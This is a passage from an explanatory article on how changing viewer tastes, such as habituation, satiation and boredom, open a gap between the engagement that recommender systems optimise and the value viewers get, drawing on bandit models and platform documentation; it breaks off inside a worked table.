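# How Viewers' Changing Tastes Separate Engagement from What Recommender Systems Are Meant to Do

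## What recommenders optimise, what they are for, and how tastes change

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a service shows each person by predicting how that person will respond. These systems arrange the rows of films on Netflix, the videos on YouTube's home page and the posts on Facebook and X. Most learn from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Engineers rely on engagement because it is plentiful and arrives quickly, and because people generally click on things they like.

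But tastes change, partly because of the viewing itself. Someone who loves one cookery video may be indifferent to the twentieth. Nobody has manipulated this viewer, and the software isn't faulty. But the record of the first nineteen videos now shows more interest than the viewer still has, so a feed built on it may serve them badly. How badly depends on how the software turns behaviour into a feed.

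### How a feed is made

X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its new "For You" algorithm in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), so the feed's steps are unusually easy to follow. According to X (2026), the May 2026 version first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. Others come from the rest of the network through a "two-tower" model, which represents the viewer and each post as lists of numbers and finds the posts whose lists closely match the viewer's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the viewer has already seen. For each remaining post, a neural network uses the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of fifteen actions. These include liking, replying and lingering, but also blocking the author and reporting the post.

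A weighted sum turns these probabilities into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Welcome actions have positive weights and hostile ones have negative weights. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a block −20. A post with a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.23. A more quarrelsome post, with chances of 8%, 6% and 0.4%, scores 0.08 + 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.30 and ranks higher, though fewer than half as many readers would like it. Even if the predictions for both posts are accurate, their order depends on the choice of weights.

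The system then sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. X scores each post independently of the others in the batch, which keeps scores consistent and lets the company store them for reuse. The network therefore gives the tenth post about a football match the same score it would have given that post alone. A later step lowers the scores of posts by an author who already appears, but X doesn't describe a similar step for repeated subjects.

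Facebook's feed follows much the same order. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, an explanatory document updated in June 2026, a lightweight model cuts the available posts to about 500, further models make predictions about them, and a relevance score determines their order. Meta says there are over 100 prediction models. For posts from accounts the viewer may not follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions of viewing time, likes, shares and screenshots. For posts from friends and followed pages, one input is how many posts of the same type, such as videos or photos, the viewer has seen in the past hour. The ranking can therefore take account of repetition, such as a fifth video in a row doing worse than the first.

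The viewer's response to the feed becomes training data. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which behaviour produces data, data shape the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see produces more behaviour.

Recommenders need frequent retraining. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that Netflix built on a large language model and tested on about a tenth of its traffic for four weeks. Netflix rarely updates the base model but often repeats a second stage of training for ranking. When the base was fresh, the second stage improved ranking accuracy on past data by roughly 35 to 50%. Two weeks later the improvement had grown to about 80%, partly because the base was out of date as popular titles and members' interests had changed. This shows that a model of an audience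 can become less useful within weeks, but it doesn't measure how fast tastes or popularity change, because the figure combines the two.

Theorists describe this with a bandit model, named after slot machines, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes only the reward of the one it picked. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents Netflix's recommendations as a contextual bandit, in which the system also has information about the visit, such as who has arrived. A greedy policy always picks the arm with the highest immediate expected reward. Scoring posts and sorting them comes close to a greedy policy. X's formula has no separate term for how a post changes the viewer's response to later posts, so any allowance for that effect would have to come through the weights.

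### What the services say they want

Netflix tells its members that its recommendation system tries to help them find something "to enjoy with ease". Further down the same page, it says it keeps updating its algorithms to predict more accurately what members are "most likely to watch". Meta likewise shifts from enjoyment to predicted behaviour, within three sentences. It says it wants people to see "content you enjoy and find interesting", so its models help select content "you're most likely to engage with".

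Each company has shifted from pursuing an intended goal to optimising a proxy. The intended goal is what a service says its recommender is for, or what the designers mean it to achieve. A proxy is a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Watching, for example, is easy to measure and is usually a fair guide to enjoyment, which is hard to measure.

YouTube and Meta set goals for their recommenders that go beyond immediate enjoyment. YouTube wants its algorithm to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". YouTube's *Recommendations* describes the core job as finding people videos they want to watch "and that will give them value". Meta wants Facebook to be valuable in the long term, not only when someone sees a post. Meta's *User Control*, from March 2026, extends the aim of showing people what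 they find valuable to Instagram and Threads.

Value to the viewer can mean how much a person enjoys the viewing at the time, or how they judge it on reflection, the next morning or at the end of the month. A horror film may do well by both standards, and a two-hour run of clips only by the first. None of the three companies says which it means, though "long-term satisfaction" is closer to the second.

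The companies know that clicks and viewing time are not enough, and they collect other evidence. YouTube sorts its signals into appeal (whether people choose a video), engagement (whether they stay with it) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). It also asks viewers to rate videos they have watched, so that the system can learn about satisfaction, "not just watch time". Facebook surveys people on whether a post was "worth your time" and trains a model to predict the answer. Yet when Meta groups its prediction models by how well they indicate value, it places the "worth your time" model below the top group, which includes the predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time. These descriptions come from pages the companies wrote for customers and people who make videos. They are evidence of what the companies claim to do, but not of how much weight a survey answer gets relative to an hour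 of watching.

Pan and colleagues at Netflix warn that a system which pushes too hard for clicks will promote clickbait and may harm long-term satisfaction. Their main goal is for members to keep their subscriptions, but they judge it impractical to optimise retention alone. So they build a proxy reward from events that happen sooner, such as whether the member played the title, finished it or gave it a thumbs-up, and test the resulting model on live traffic. Often a model that looked better on past data leaves the measures of long-term satisfaction unchanged or makes them worse. When that happens, they usually suspect that the proxy reward is at fault.

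Li and colleagues take the same approach further. They define the ranker's objective as expected long-term member utility, a proxy for satisfaction and retention. In training, they give extra weight to viewing that tends to be followed by return visits, wider exploration of the catalogue and sustained use. This is plainly a better target than the next click, but return visits are still a form of engagement. It can be hard to distinguish a member who comes back each evening out of habit and gets little from it from one who comes back delighted.

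### Habituation, satiation, boredom and growing to like

A preference shift is a change over time in how a viewer responds to the same kind of content. It can be a change of character or opinion, but most of the shifts that matter here are smaller and may reverse within days.

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly, as when a viewer stops noticing the opening music of a series. Satiation is a temporary drop in enjoyment caused by recent consumption, as when someone tires of a song but enjoys it again after a week without it. Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting something other than what is available, and satiation often causes it.

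Satiation and boredom may be hard to tell apart in a log of clicks, although they call for different treatment. A viewer satiated with cookery videos needs only a temporary break from them. A bored viewer may close the app, or may flick faster through the feed looking for something better, which raises some counts of engagement. Li and colleagues leave very short plays out of the viewing history they feed to their ranker, because these plays add little accuracy for the space they take up. This is sensible, but a few titles started and dropped may also be the earliest sign that a viewer is getting tired of what they are shown.

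Repeated exposure can also make people like something more. A style of music that seems strange on first hearing may be enjoyable by the fifth, and psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect when familiarity alone produces the liking. Early responses overestimate an item's long-term appeal when viewers become satiated, and underestimate it when the item is an acquired taste. If a system drops such an item after one cool reception, it gets no later responses to correct the estimate.

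The services already know that viewers' tastes change. YouTube tells video makers that their own tastes have changed over time and that its system adapts. Netflix gives recent viewing more weight than old viewing. These systems follow a change after it has shown up in behaviour. To predict how the next forty recommendations will change a viewer's tastes, a service would also need a model of how viewing changes the viewer.

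### Viewers who change as they watch

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, survey mathematical models of that kind and find two different motives behind them. Some papers start from concerns about polarisation, echo chambers and manipulation, and examine how a recommender might shift people's opinions. Others treat preference shifts as natural, the result of people habituating to content or getting bored of it. These natural shifts aren't directly connected to the social harms, but Dean and colleagues point out that they may still separate a recommender's intended goal from what it actually optimises. They make this point in passing and don't measure the effect. This concern differs from the familiar one about manipulation because it could apply even to a service that never shifted anyone's opinions.

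Dean and colleagues call a preference shift "natural" if it arises from ordinary psychology. Researchers who want to assign causes use the word more strictly, for the shift that would occur without the recommender's influence, which some studies approximate by recommending at random. They call a shift "induced" if the recommender's choices cause it. If a viewer tires of cookery because the feed served forty cookery videos, the shift is natural in the first sense but induced in the stricter one. An induced shift counts as steering only if the system favours certain items because of the change in taste they bring about.

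Dean and colleagues propose describing such cases with what they call formal interaction models. The viewer has an internal state, such as an interest, an opinion or a level of attention. One equation gives the effect of each recommendation on the state, and another gives the behaviour that the state produces. The recommender has its own state and equations, and each side's output is the other side's input. A model qualifies only if recommendations alter the viewer's state. In some of the models they survey, tastes drift towards what the system recommends, and in others they drift away from it. Some models include a memory of past recommendations, which can lead to boredom or loyalty, and in some, tastes change with the seasons.

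Their introductory example is a model of boredom with a single viewer, whose state is an attention span. Leaving out random noise, the two equations are:

next attention = 0.5 × attention + video quality

watch time = video quality × attention

Each video halves the viewer's attention and then adds the video's quality to it. If every video has quality *q*, attention settles at 2*q*, where the loss equals the gain. After a long run of quality-1 videos, attention is 2, and another quality-1 video earns 1 × 2 = 2 units of watch time. The same video earns only 1 unit after a long run of quality-0.5 videos, because those earlier recommendations leave attention at 1.

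A quality-1 video gets 1 unit of engagement from the viewer who has just watched a run of poor videos. A quality-0.5 video gets 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit from the viewer who has just watched a run of good ones. A system that treats attention as constant will rate the two videos equally, although the first is twice as good. More data of the same sort will not correct this mistake unless the system also accounts for what each viewer watched beforehand.

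In this example a greedy policy does no harm, because the best video for watch time now is also the best for attention later. That changes if the catalogue also includes a lurid video that holds people as if its quality were 1.2 but restores attention as if it were 0.5. Starting from an attention of 2, a greedy policy picks the lurid video, since 2.4 units of watch time is more than 2. It keeps picking lurid videos, because 1.2 times any level of attention is more than 1 times that level. Watch time runs 2.4, 1.8, 1.5, 1.35 and sinks towards 1.2, whereas the better video would have produced 2 every time. By the third video the greedy policy is already behind in total watch time. Retraining doesn't help, because each new comparison confirms that the lurid video produces more immediate watch time.

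Dean and colleagues offer the attention example to build intuition, and its 0.5 is not based on data about real viewers. The example also leaves out satiation in the proper sense, because the model does not distinguish between kinds of content. A viewer in it would never tire of watching equally good cookery videos. Other models do include satiation, such as bandits whose arms give smaller rewards when the system has used them recently.

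### Three routes from changing taste to a gap

There are three ways in which a changing taste can open a gap between engagement and the intended goal:

1. The system looks only at the next response, so the cost of wearing out a viewer's interest never enters the score.
2. The system assumes fixed tastes and misreads the data, taking a passing state for a lasting preference.
3. People go on watching after enjoyment has faded, so engagement stays up while value to the viewer falls.

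The lurid video illustrates the short horizon. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives an everyday example of the misreading. A friend is awaiting tests for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read everything about it. The results are reassuring and you both move on, but the feed may keep showing you material about the illness. Dean and colleagues trace the assumption of fixed tastes to standard designs, including the two-tower models that X still uses to find candidates. A service that recomputes its picture of the viewer from fresh history will reduce the error, but it will still lag behind changes in the viewer's tastes.

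Watching without enjoyment is the most difficult of the three because better long-term prediction does not fix it. Even if a system could predict a year ahead with a perfect model of habituation, a target of total watch time would only make it better at increasing watch time. Trattner observes that a person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and that watch time alone cannot reliably separate these. Dean and colleagues mention models in which viewers stay longer than they intended. The problem is the measure itself, and only other evidence about value, such as a survey answer or a considered choice, can reveal it.

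None of the three routes requires anyone to intend manipulation. Lerman calls this sort of mismatch "functional, not intended", meaning that the system works as designed but the signals it optimises diverge from what people value. Her paper argues for that position but does not measure the size of the mismatch. Steering is a further possibility, since a system that optimises hard over a long horizon may find recommendations that score well on its objective by changing the viewer. Researchers have mostly used simulations to distinguish the effects of steering from shifts that would have happened anyway.

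## Models with fixed tastes: when more engagement means less value

Engagement and value can diverge even when a viewer's tastes never change. Measuring how much habituation and boredom add to this gap requires knowing how large it can be without them. In several theoretical models, viewers' tastes are fixed, so any gap between engagement and value must have a cause other than changing tastes.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with the example of a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl, but the guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will move them out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without hesitation. When a service judges its content by how much people consume, its operators face the same problem,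 and they also can't tell whether the content is more like chips or salad.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a viewer watches a stream of items one at a time, and two selves share control. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the viewer goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay or leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. They treat its preferences as the viewer's real ones, so utility, the economists' term for value to the viewer, means value as the reflective self judges it.

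Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective self still wants more.
- *W* is what the viewer could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self and carries the viewer on to the next.

The service in this model aims to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out advertising and profit to show that the problem would remain without them. The service can't observe utility, only how long sessions last, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users. This inference would be correct if *p* were zero and every item were equally good.

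A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants more. This phase has a probability 1 − *q* of ending after each item, so it lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, or five items if *q* is 0.8. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but it can only act when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The viewer watches one extra item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) extra items. Hence:

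mean session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The viewer gets value from items only in the first phase but gives up time in both:

utility = v/(1 − q) − W × mean session length

The reflective self anticipates all of this, including its own loss of control, and stays away if the total is negative. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| q | p | Mean session length | Utility |
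|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 items, if the viewer came | −4, so the viewer quits |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 items | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 items | 9 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 makes sessions 50% longer and cuts the viewer's utility by 75%. The three additional items all fall in the second phase, where each one gives the viewer no benefit and lowers utility by 1. At *p* = 5/6, visiting and staying away have equal utility, and above that the viewer stops coming. A service that tracked engagement as *p* rose would see it climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who quit "cold turkey", often after being among the heaviest users.

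They also prove that, when only *p* varies, the content that maximises session length always leaves the viewer with a utility of zero. A service that knew the point at which the viewer would leave would therefore stop just short of it, at ten-item sessions that do the viewer no good. A longer horizon wouldn't help, because the service already accounts for the risk of losing the viewer. The problem is that it maximises session length instead of the viewer's utility.

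Raising *q*, by contrast, makes the viewer better off. If *q* goes from 0.8 to 0.9 while *p* stays at 0.5, sessions lengthen from 6 items to 11 and utility rises from 4 to 9.

### Why session length can't tell the two cases apart

Suppose a service tests two changes to its feed, each on a random group of users, and both lengthen the average session from six items to nine. The first change does this by raising *p* to 0.8, and the second by raising *q* to 0.875. Session length rises by the same 50% in both groups, but utility falls to 1 in the first and rises to 7 in the second.

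Even with the full distribution of session lengths rather than just the average, an analyst can at best recover the values of *q* and *p* without knowing which is which. In the model, session length depends on two independent random waits, one set by *q* and one by *p*, and swapping the two values leaves the distribution unchanged. The swap can change the value of a visit, though. If each item is worth 5, a visit is worth 31 when *q* is 0.875 and *p* is 0.5. With the values swapped it is worth 1, which is still enough to bring the viewer back.

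Telling them apart requires other evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many people come as well as how long they stay, because a rise in *p* drives away people with better things to do while lengthening the sessions of those who remain. A survey after each session could also help, because if *p* is larger than *q*, utility falls with length once sessions are long enough, and if *q* is larger, it rises. A platform could also insert a break into the feed and see who leaves. Viewers who still want more will mostly continue, while those held only by impulse get a chance to leave.

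Users' reports that they regret time spent online helped motivate the model, but Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate *p* or *q* for any actual service. The table shows what could happen, and finding out how often it does would require data from real services.

### The gap depends on the catalogue

A service should not always drive *p* down to zero, because gripping content is often better content as well. Suppose that *v* rises along with *p*, so that an item's value is 2 + *p*, and keep *q* at 0.8. Utility is then 5 when *p* is zero, climbs to about 6.5 when *p* is 0.55, and then falls, reaching zero when *p* is just above 0.9. Session length increases throughout, so engagement is a good guide to utility until *p* reaches about 0.55 and a bad one after that.

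Engagement and utility can also diverge without an impulsive self. For example, a short tutorial might have parts worth 3 each and a *q* of 0.5, while a padded one has parts worth 1.5 each and a *q* of 0.8. Even if *p* is zero for both, people watch an average of two parts of the short tutorial and five of the padded one. A service that maximises viewing will therefore promote the padded one, even though people get a utility of 2.5 from it and 4 from the short one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when engagement and utility favour different content in their model, the more engaging content has either a higher *p* or both a higher *q* and a lower *v*.

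Engagement is therefore a decent proxy when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. The proof shows that if *p* never exceeds 0.05, values all lie within 0.1 of 2, and sessions at the viewer's optimum last five items, then maximising engagement lowers the viewer's utility by at most about 1.1, from roughly 5. Almost all of that bound comes from the differences in value, which add up over a session. With fixed tastes, the loss therefore depends on the catalogue and can range from close to nothing to the viewer's entire benefit.

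Some of the assumptions favor the viewer. The reflective self forecasts the average visit correctly, so utility never drops below zero. Someone who kept underestimating how long they would stay could go on making visits that left them worse off. Other assumptions are less favorable. For instance, the viewer can't train the feed by refusing tempting items, as far-sighted users can in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025).

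The viewer in this model tires within a session but always returns fresh. *q* describes having had enough for the night, but the model doesn't cover growing tired of cookery videos over a month. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat users as static, and mention that a fuller model should include habit formation.

### A case for having both

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) gives the best reason to doubt that a service must choose between engagement and value. It models a viewer who has no impulsive self. In each round, the service shows two items, and the viewer picks the one worth more to them at that moment, or does something else if that is worth more. Engagement is the share of rounds in which the viewer picks an item.

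Popular items have the same basic value for everyone, which is 1 in the main example, where doing something else is worth 0. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few enthusiasts. If one viewer in a hundred is an enthusiast, the item is worth 99 to that viewer, which makes the average over all viewers zero. Each item's value also has a random part, so people don't choose the same way every time.

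If the service shows two popular items, the viewer picks one of them 84% of the time and gets a utility of 1.86 per round. If the service replaces one popular item with a niche one, an ordinary viewer's chance of picking something falls to 76% and their utility falls to 1.41, while an enthusiast's chance rises to nearly 100% and their utility rises to about 99.

The swap raises the chance of a pick by 16 percentage points for one person and lowers it by 9 for each of the other ninety-nine, so engagement falls. Total utility still rises, because the enthusiast's gain is larger than everyone else's small losses combined. Engagement doesn't reflect this because a pick counts once however much the viewer enjoys it, and because a viewer who already picks something 84% of the time has little room to pick more. Besbes and colleagues prove that, if enthusiasts are rare enough, a service that maximises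 engagement will never show a niche item.

They then propose a policy that experiments. It first shows everyone one popular and one niche item, and updates its estimate of whether the viewer is an enthusiast after each choice. As soon as the estimate falls below its starting point, the policy switches to showing two popular items. For ordinary viewers, this usually takes one round, because they pick the niche item only 9% of the time. Enthusiasts almost always pick it, so one refusal is nearly conclusive. The experiment makes one round slightly worse for an ordinary viewer but benefits an enthusiast for as long as they use the service.

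How much the experiment costs therefore depends on how far ahead the service looks. Besbes and colleagues express this with a discount factor, the weight a service gives to each round relative to the one before. A factor of 0.99, for example, corresponds to a horizon of roughly a hundred rounds. When enthusiasts are very rare, the experimenting policy compares with the engagement-maximising one as follows:

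| Discount factor | Rough horizon | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | this round only | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient service that maximizes only engagement thus leaves its viewers with about 65% of the utility they could have had, and gains about 0.01% in engagement by doing so. The two aims do conflict, but a service could give viewers nearly the best possible outcome while losing almost no engagement, and it wouldn't need to measure utility to do so.

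The result doesn't depend entirely on the service knowing the odds in advance. Besbes and colleagues simulate a simpler policy that shows a mixture for a fixed number of rounds and then serves whichever type the viewer picked more often. They replace the two-value niche with a smoother range of tastes. When few viewers like niche items and the service is patient, engagement again hardly changes and utility rises substantially.

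### Testing the assumptions

The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that enthusiasts value niche items at 99. The model raises this value in proportion as enthusiasts become rarer, so that together they always contribute about 1 unit of utility per viewer per round. If the one enthusiast in a hundred valued niche items at 5 instead, the same formulas would put the long-run gain below 2%. Some people may well care about an obscure genre a hundred times as much as others care about a hit, but the model assumes this without evidence. The finding that a patient service can tolerate the losses from experimenting is more robust than the finding that viewers would be 54% better off.

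Showing two items at a time also limits the engagement lost to the experiment, because an ordinary viewer who dislikes the niche item can take the popular one. A feed that plays one video at a time doesn't offer that choice, and by the same formulas an ordinary viewer's chance of watching would fall from 73% to 27% in the experimental round. A patient service could still accept that loss once. But a real catalogue contains many niches, and each needs its own trial. Besbes and colleagues do not resolve the case of many niches.

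Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, drop the most consequential assumption, that people pick what is best for them. They score each item on enrichment, the benefit the viewer really wants, and temptation, its immediate pull. Their model describes which item viewers choose, based on a weighted mix of the two scores, rather than how long viewers stay, which is the subject of the two-selves model.

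Suppose a viewer gives enrichment a weight of one quarter and temptation a weight of three quarters. A documentary with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 1 scores 2, while a compilation of pranks with an enrichment of 0 and a temptation of 8 scores 6. If the service offers only the documentary, the viewer watches it and gains 5, provided nothing off the service scores higher. If it offers both, the viewer watches the pranks and gains nothing. An additional option can't harm viewers who always choose what is best for them, but Anwar and colleagues point out that one bad option can do any amount of harm to viewers open to temptation.

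This undermines the experimenting policy, which treats a pick as evidence of value. If the niche item is the prank compilation, the policy will classify a tempted viewer as an enthusiast and keep showing pranks, and measured engagement will be high. The two-selves model shows the same problem numerically. With *q* at 0.8, the viewer does best when *p* is zero and sessions last five items, but engagement peaks at ten items. A service that did what was best for this viewer would lose half its engagement, and no amount of patience would make that loss negligible.

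Besbes and colleagues have therefore answered the claim that engagement and value must conflict, but only for viewers whose choices follow their interests. That assumption is plausible for someone choosing a film for the evening from a page of titles, but much less so for someone watching a feed that starts the next clip automatically. Besbes and colleagues list inconsistent preferences, satiation and tastes that change over time among the extensions they leave for later.

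### When a satisfied viewer leaves

The experimenting service benefits from pleasing people because a pleased viewer picks again in the next round. But satisfaction can also end a visit. Someone who opens an app to find out which of two phones to buy will close it once they have the answer.

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) studies a service that profits from the attention of a person with fixed tastes. The person is entirely rational, has no impulsive self and can leave at any time. The service knows their preferences perfectly and controls all the information they receive. When it maximises engagement, the person ends up no better off than if they had received no information. The service does this through "dilution", offering nothing useful most of the time and occasionally an item informative enough to answer their question.

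An example in an earlier version, by Hébert and Zhong (2022), shows why a person would accept this. The person must choose between two options that seem equally good. A right choice is worth 1, a wrong choice is worth −1, and each unit of waiting time subtracts 2. The person does best with a fairly quick answer that is right 73% of the time, which is worth 0.24 after subtracting for the wait. An answer that is right 92% of the time but takes more than three and a half times as long is worth only 0.02. That is still better than guessing, which is worth 0, so the person waits, and the service's engagement rises by the same factor as the wait. An even rarer and more decisive answer would reduce the benefit to zero.

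Zero is a limiting case, because no real service has perfect knowledge or complete control. The result also depends on the service being able to change the person's beliefs in one jump. Hébert and Zhong show that, with two possible answers, a person whose beliefs could only shift gradually would get the outcome they would have chosen for themselves. In the model by Besbes and colleagues, the service treats viewers better as it learns more about them, because it earns more when they are pleased. In Hébert and Zhong's model, a fully informed service uses what it knows to delay satisfying the person. Whether a real recommender is more like the first model or the second depends largely on whether people come to it for company through the evening or for something they can finish.

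### What patience is worth when tastes stay fixed

Looking ahead helped Besbes and colleagues' service because it had something to learn. Anwar and colleagues instead examine a service that aims to maximise the enrichment viewers actually get and already has full information about how enriching and how tempting every item is for each viewer. It lacks only information about what else the viewer could be doing at that moment.

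Such a service has to consider how much a title would benefit the viewer, how likely they are to choose something else, and how good that alternative is. The most enriching title may not be the best recommendation, because the viewer may not watch it. One of the three once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. If the viewer would otherwise revise for an exam, the best recommendation may be one that is easy to refuse.

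But the service doesn't have to plan ahead. It can follow a greedy policy, recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round without considering later rounds. Anwar and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal over any number of rounds. It works because watching an item uses up that item and changes nothing else about the viewer. The documentary will be worth as much tomorrow whether the viewer watches pranks or opera tonight.

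So when tastes are fixed, a short horizon hurts a service only by limiting what it learns, and any remaining gap comes from the choice of target. The lurid video in the earlier attention example did not meet the condition this proof relies on, because each showing reduced the engagement the next video could get.

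## Models of satiation: when each showing lowers the next response

The proof by Anwar and colleagues doesn't carry over to viewers who tire of what they watch. Over the past decade, theorists have built several bandit models in which each showing lowers the response to the next. The models are simple enough that theorists can calculate how much a service loses by considering only the next response, or by treating tastes as fixed.

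The classical bandit model has no satiation. Each arm gives random rewards with a fixed average. The system doesn't know the averages, so it has to use some turns to try arms that may turn out badly and the rest to play the arm that looks best so far. Theorists judge a method by its regret, which is the total reward a fully informed policy would collect minus the total the method collects. Because the averages never change, a system that has found the best arm should play it forever. A music service that followed this rule would play one song on repeat, and Dean and colleagues cite a field test that found the assumption of fixed average rewards to be false for recommendations.

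### Rewards that wear out and rewards that recover

In *Rotting Bandits*, Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017) let an arm's average reward fall with the number of times the system has played it. The fall is permanent. Their examples are advertisements that lose their effect and articles whose click rates drop with exposure.

If the system knows how fast each arm wears out, a greedy policy is still optimal. Each arm is like a stack of coins with the most valuable on top, and the system may take only the top coin from any stack. In ten turns it can't do better than the ten most valuable coins, and a greedy policy collects exactly those. A coin left for later keeps the same value, so the system gains nothing by waiting.

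Foresight therefore doesn't help when rewards fall, but lifetime averages become misleading. In one of their simulations, Levine and colleagues use an arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 1 for its first 7,500 plays and 0.4 after that. Over 30,000 rounds, the best policy plays the second arm 7,500 times and then switches to the first, for a total reward of 18,750. A system that ranked the arms by their lifetime averages would never switch, because the second arm's average is still 0.55 at the end, and it would collect only 16,500. Levine and colleagues' method averages only recent plays, and it did better in this simulation than three established algorithms.

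The greedy policy depends on items keeping their value until they are shown. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2026) prove in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* that it can fail badly when one arm loses value with use and another loses value as time passes. In an invented example, a documentary series is worth 1 for each of five episodes, whenever the viewer sees them, while news coverage is worth 0.9 in each of the next five rounds and nothing after that. Over ten rounds, a greedy policy shows the documentaries first and collects only 5, because the news is worthless by the time they finish. Showing the news first collects 9.5.

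Satiation reverses with rest, so neither kind of decline is satiation. Seznec and colleagues point out that this is why earlier researchers modeling boredom had to use a more general framework. In *Recharging Bandits*, Immorlica describes a model in which an arm's expected reward rises with the time since the system last played it. The rise is concave, so the first hour of rest restores more than the second.

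Pike-Burke and Grünewälder (2019), in *Recovering Bandits*, let the reward depend in almost any way on the time since the last showing. Someone may want to wait before rewatching a favourite film, but may lose interest in a series after too long a gap between episodes. Their simplest argument for planning has two arms, currently worth 1.01 and 1. The first will double in value if the system doesn't show it for a round, and the second will stay the same. A greedy policy shows the first and then the second, and gets 1.01 and then 1. The opposite order gets 1 and then 2.02.

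When viewers' responses recover between showings, waiting to repeat an item can be worthwhile, but the best schedule is hard to calculate. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, note that finding it is NP-hard even for a system that knows every recovery curve, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Their method guarantees about 63% of the best possible reward in the long run, on average, whereas the previous guarantee for a feed showing one item at a time was 25%. The method first chooses how often to show each item, such as once every six rounds, and then fits these intervals together as well as it can. Both percentages are worst-case guarantees, and results in ordinary cases may be much better.

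### A running total of satiation

Models based on the last showing have a short memory. A viewer who saw ten cookery videos yesterday and one who saw a single cookery video at the same time as the last of the ten are in the same state today. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give the viewer a separate level of satiation with each item instead. Leaving out random noise, their two equations are:

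satiation = γ × (previous satiation + 1 if the system has just shown the item)

reward = b − λ × satiation

The base reward *b* is what the item is worth to a rested viewer. The retention factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of satiation that carries over from one step to the next. The last number, λ, measures how strongly satiation lowers the reward.

With γ at 0.5, an item shown repeatedly has a satiation level of 0 at its first showing, then 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. Each showing raises the level by less than the one before. When the system stops showing the item, the level halves at every step. If γ is 0.9, ten showings in a row leave the level at 5.9 and a single showing leaves it at 0.9, so a viewer who has just seen the item ten times needs a much longer break from it.

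Satiation can push the reward below zero. Leqi and colleagues suggest letting one arm stand for recommending nothing, with a reward that is always 0, so that a plan could include scheduled breaks.

A greedy policy is optimal in this model when all the items share the same *b*, γ and λ, as with three genres that someone likes equally and tires of equally fast. Each pair of showings of the same item lowers the total reward by λ × γ^gap, where the gap is the number of steps between them. If γ is 0.5 and λ is 1, the reduction is 0.5 for two showings in a row and 0.125 for two showings three steps apart. The total reward is the sum of the base rewards minus the reductions from all such pairs. Since the base rewards are equal, the way to maximize the total is to keep showings of the same item as far apart as possible, and taking the items in turn does this.

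When items are alike, a greedy policy shows them in turn without any planning, because the item the viewer has gone longest without always has the lowest satiation. With three such items, satiation settles at about 0.14 each time an item's turn comes, compared with 1 for an item shown continuously. The service doesn't need to know *b*, γ or λ. Leqi and colleagues connect the result to old marketing findings that shoppers switched between brands even after researchers accounted for price and promotion.

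### Two unequal items and four showings

Most catalogues contain unequal items. Leqi and colleagues show how to construct cases where greedy play fails, and the smallest useful case has two items and four steps. Both items have λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, but the base reward is 1 for item A and 1.875 for item B.

| Step | Greedy choice | Satiation with B | Reward | Better choice | Satiation with B | Reward |
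|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | 1.875 | B | 0 | 1.875 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | 1.375 | B | 0.5 | 1.375 |
| 3 | B | 0.75 | 1.125 | A | 0.75 | 1 |
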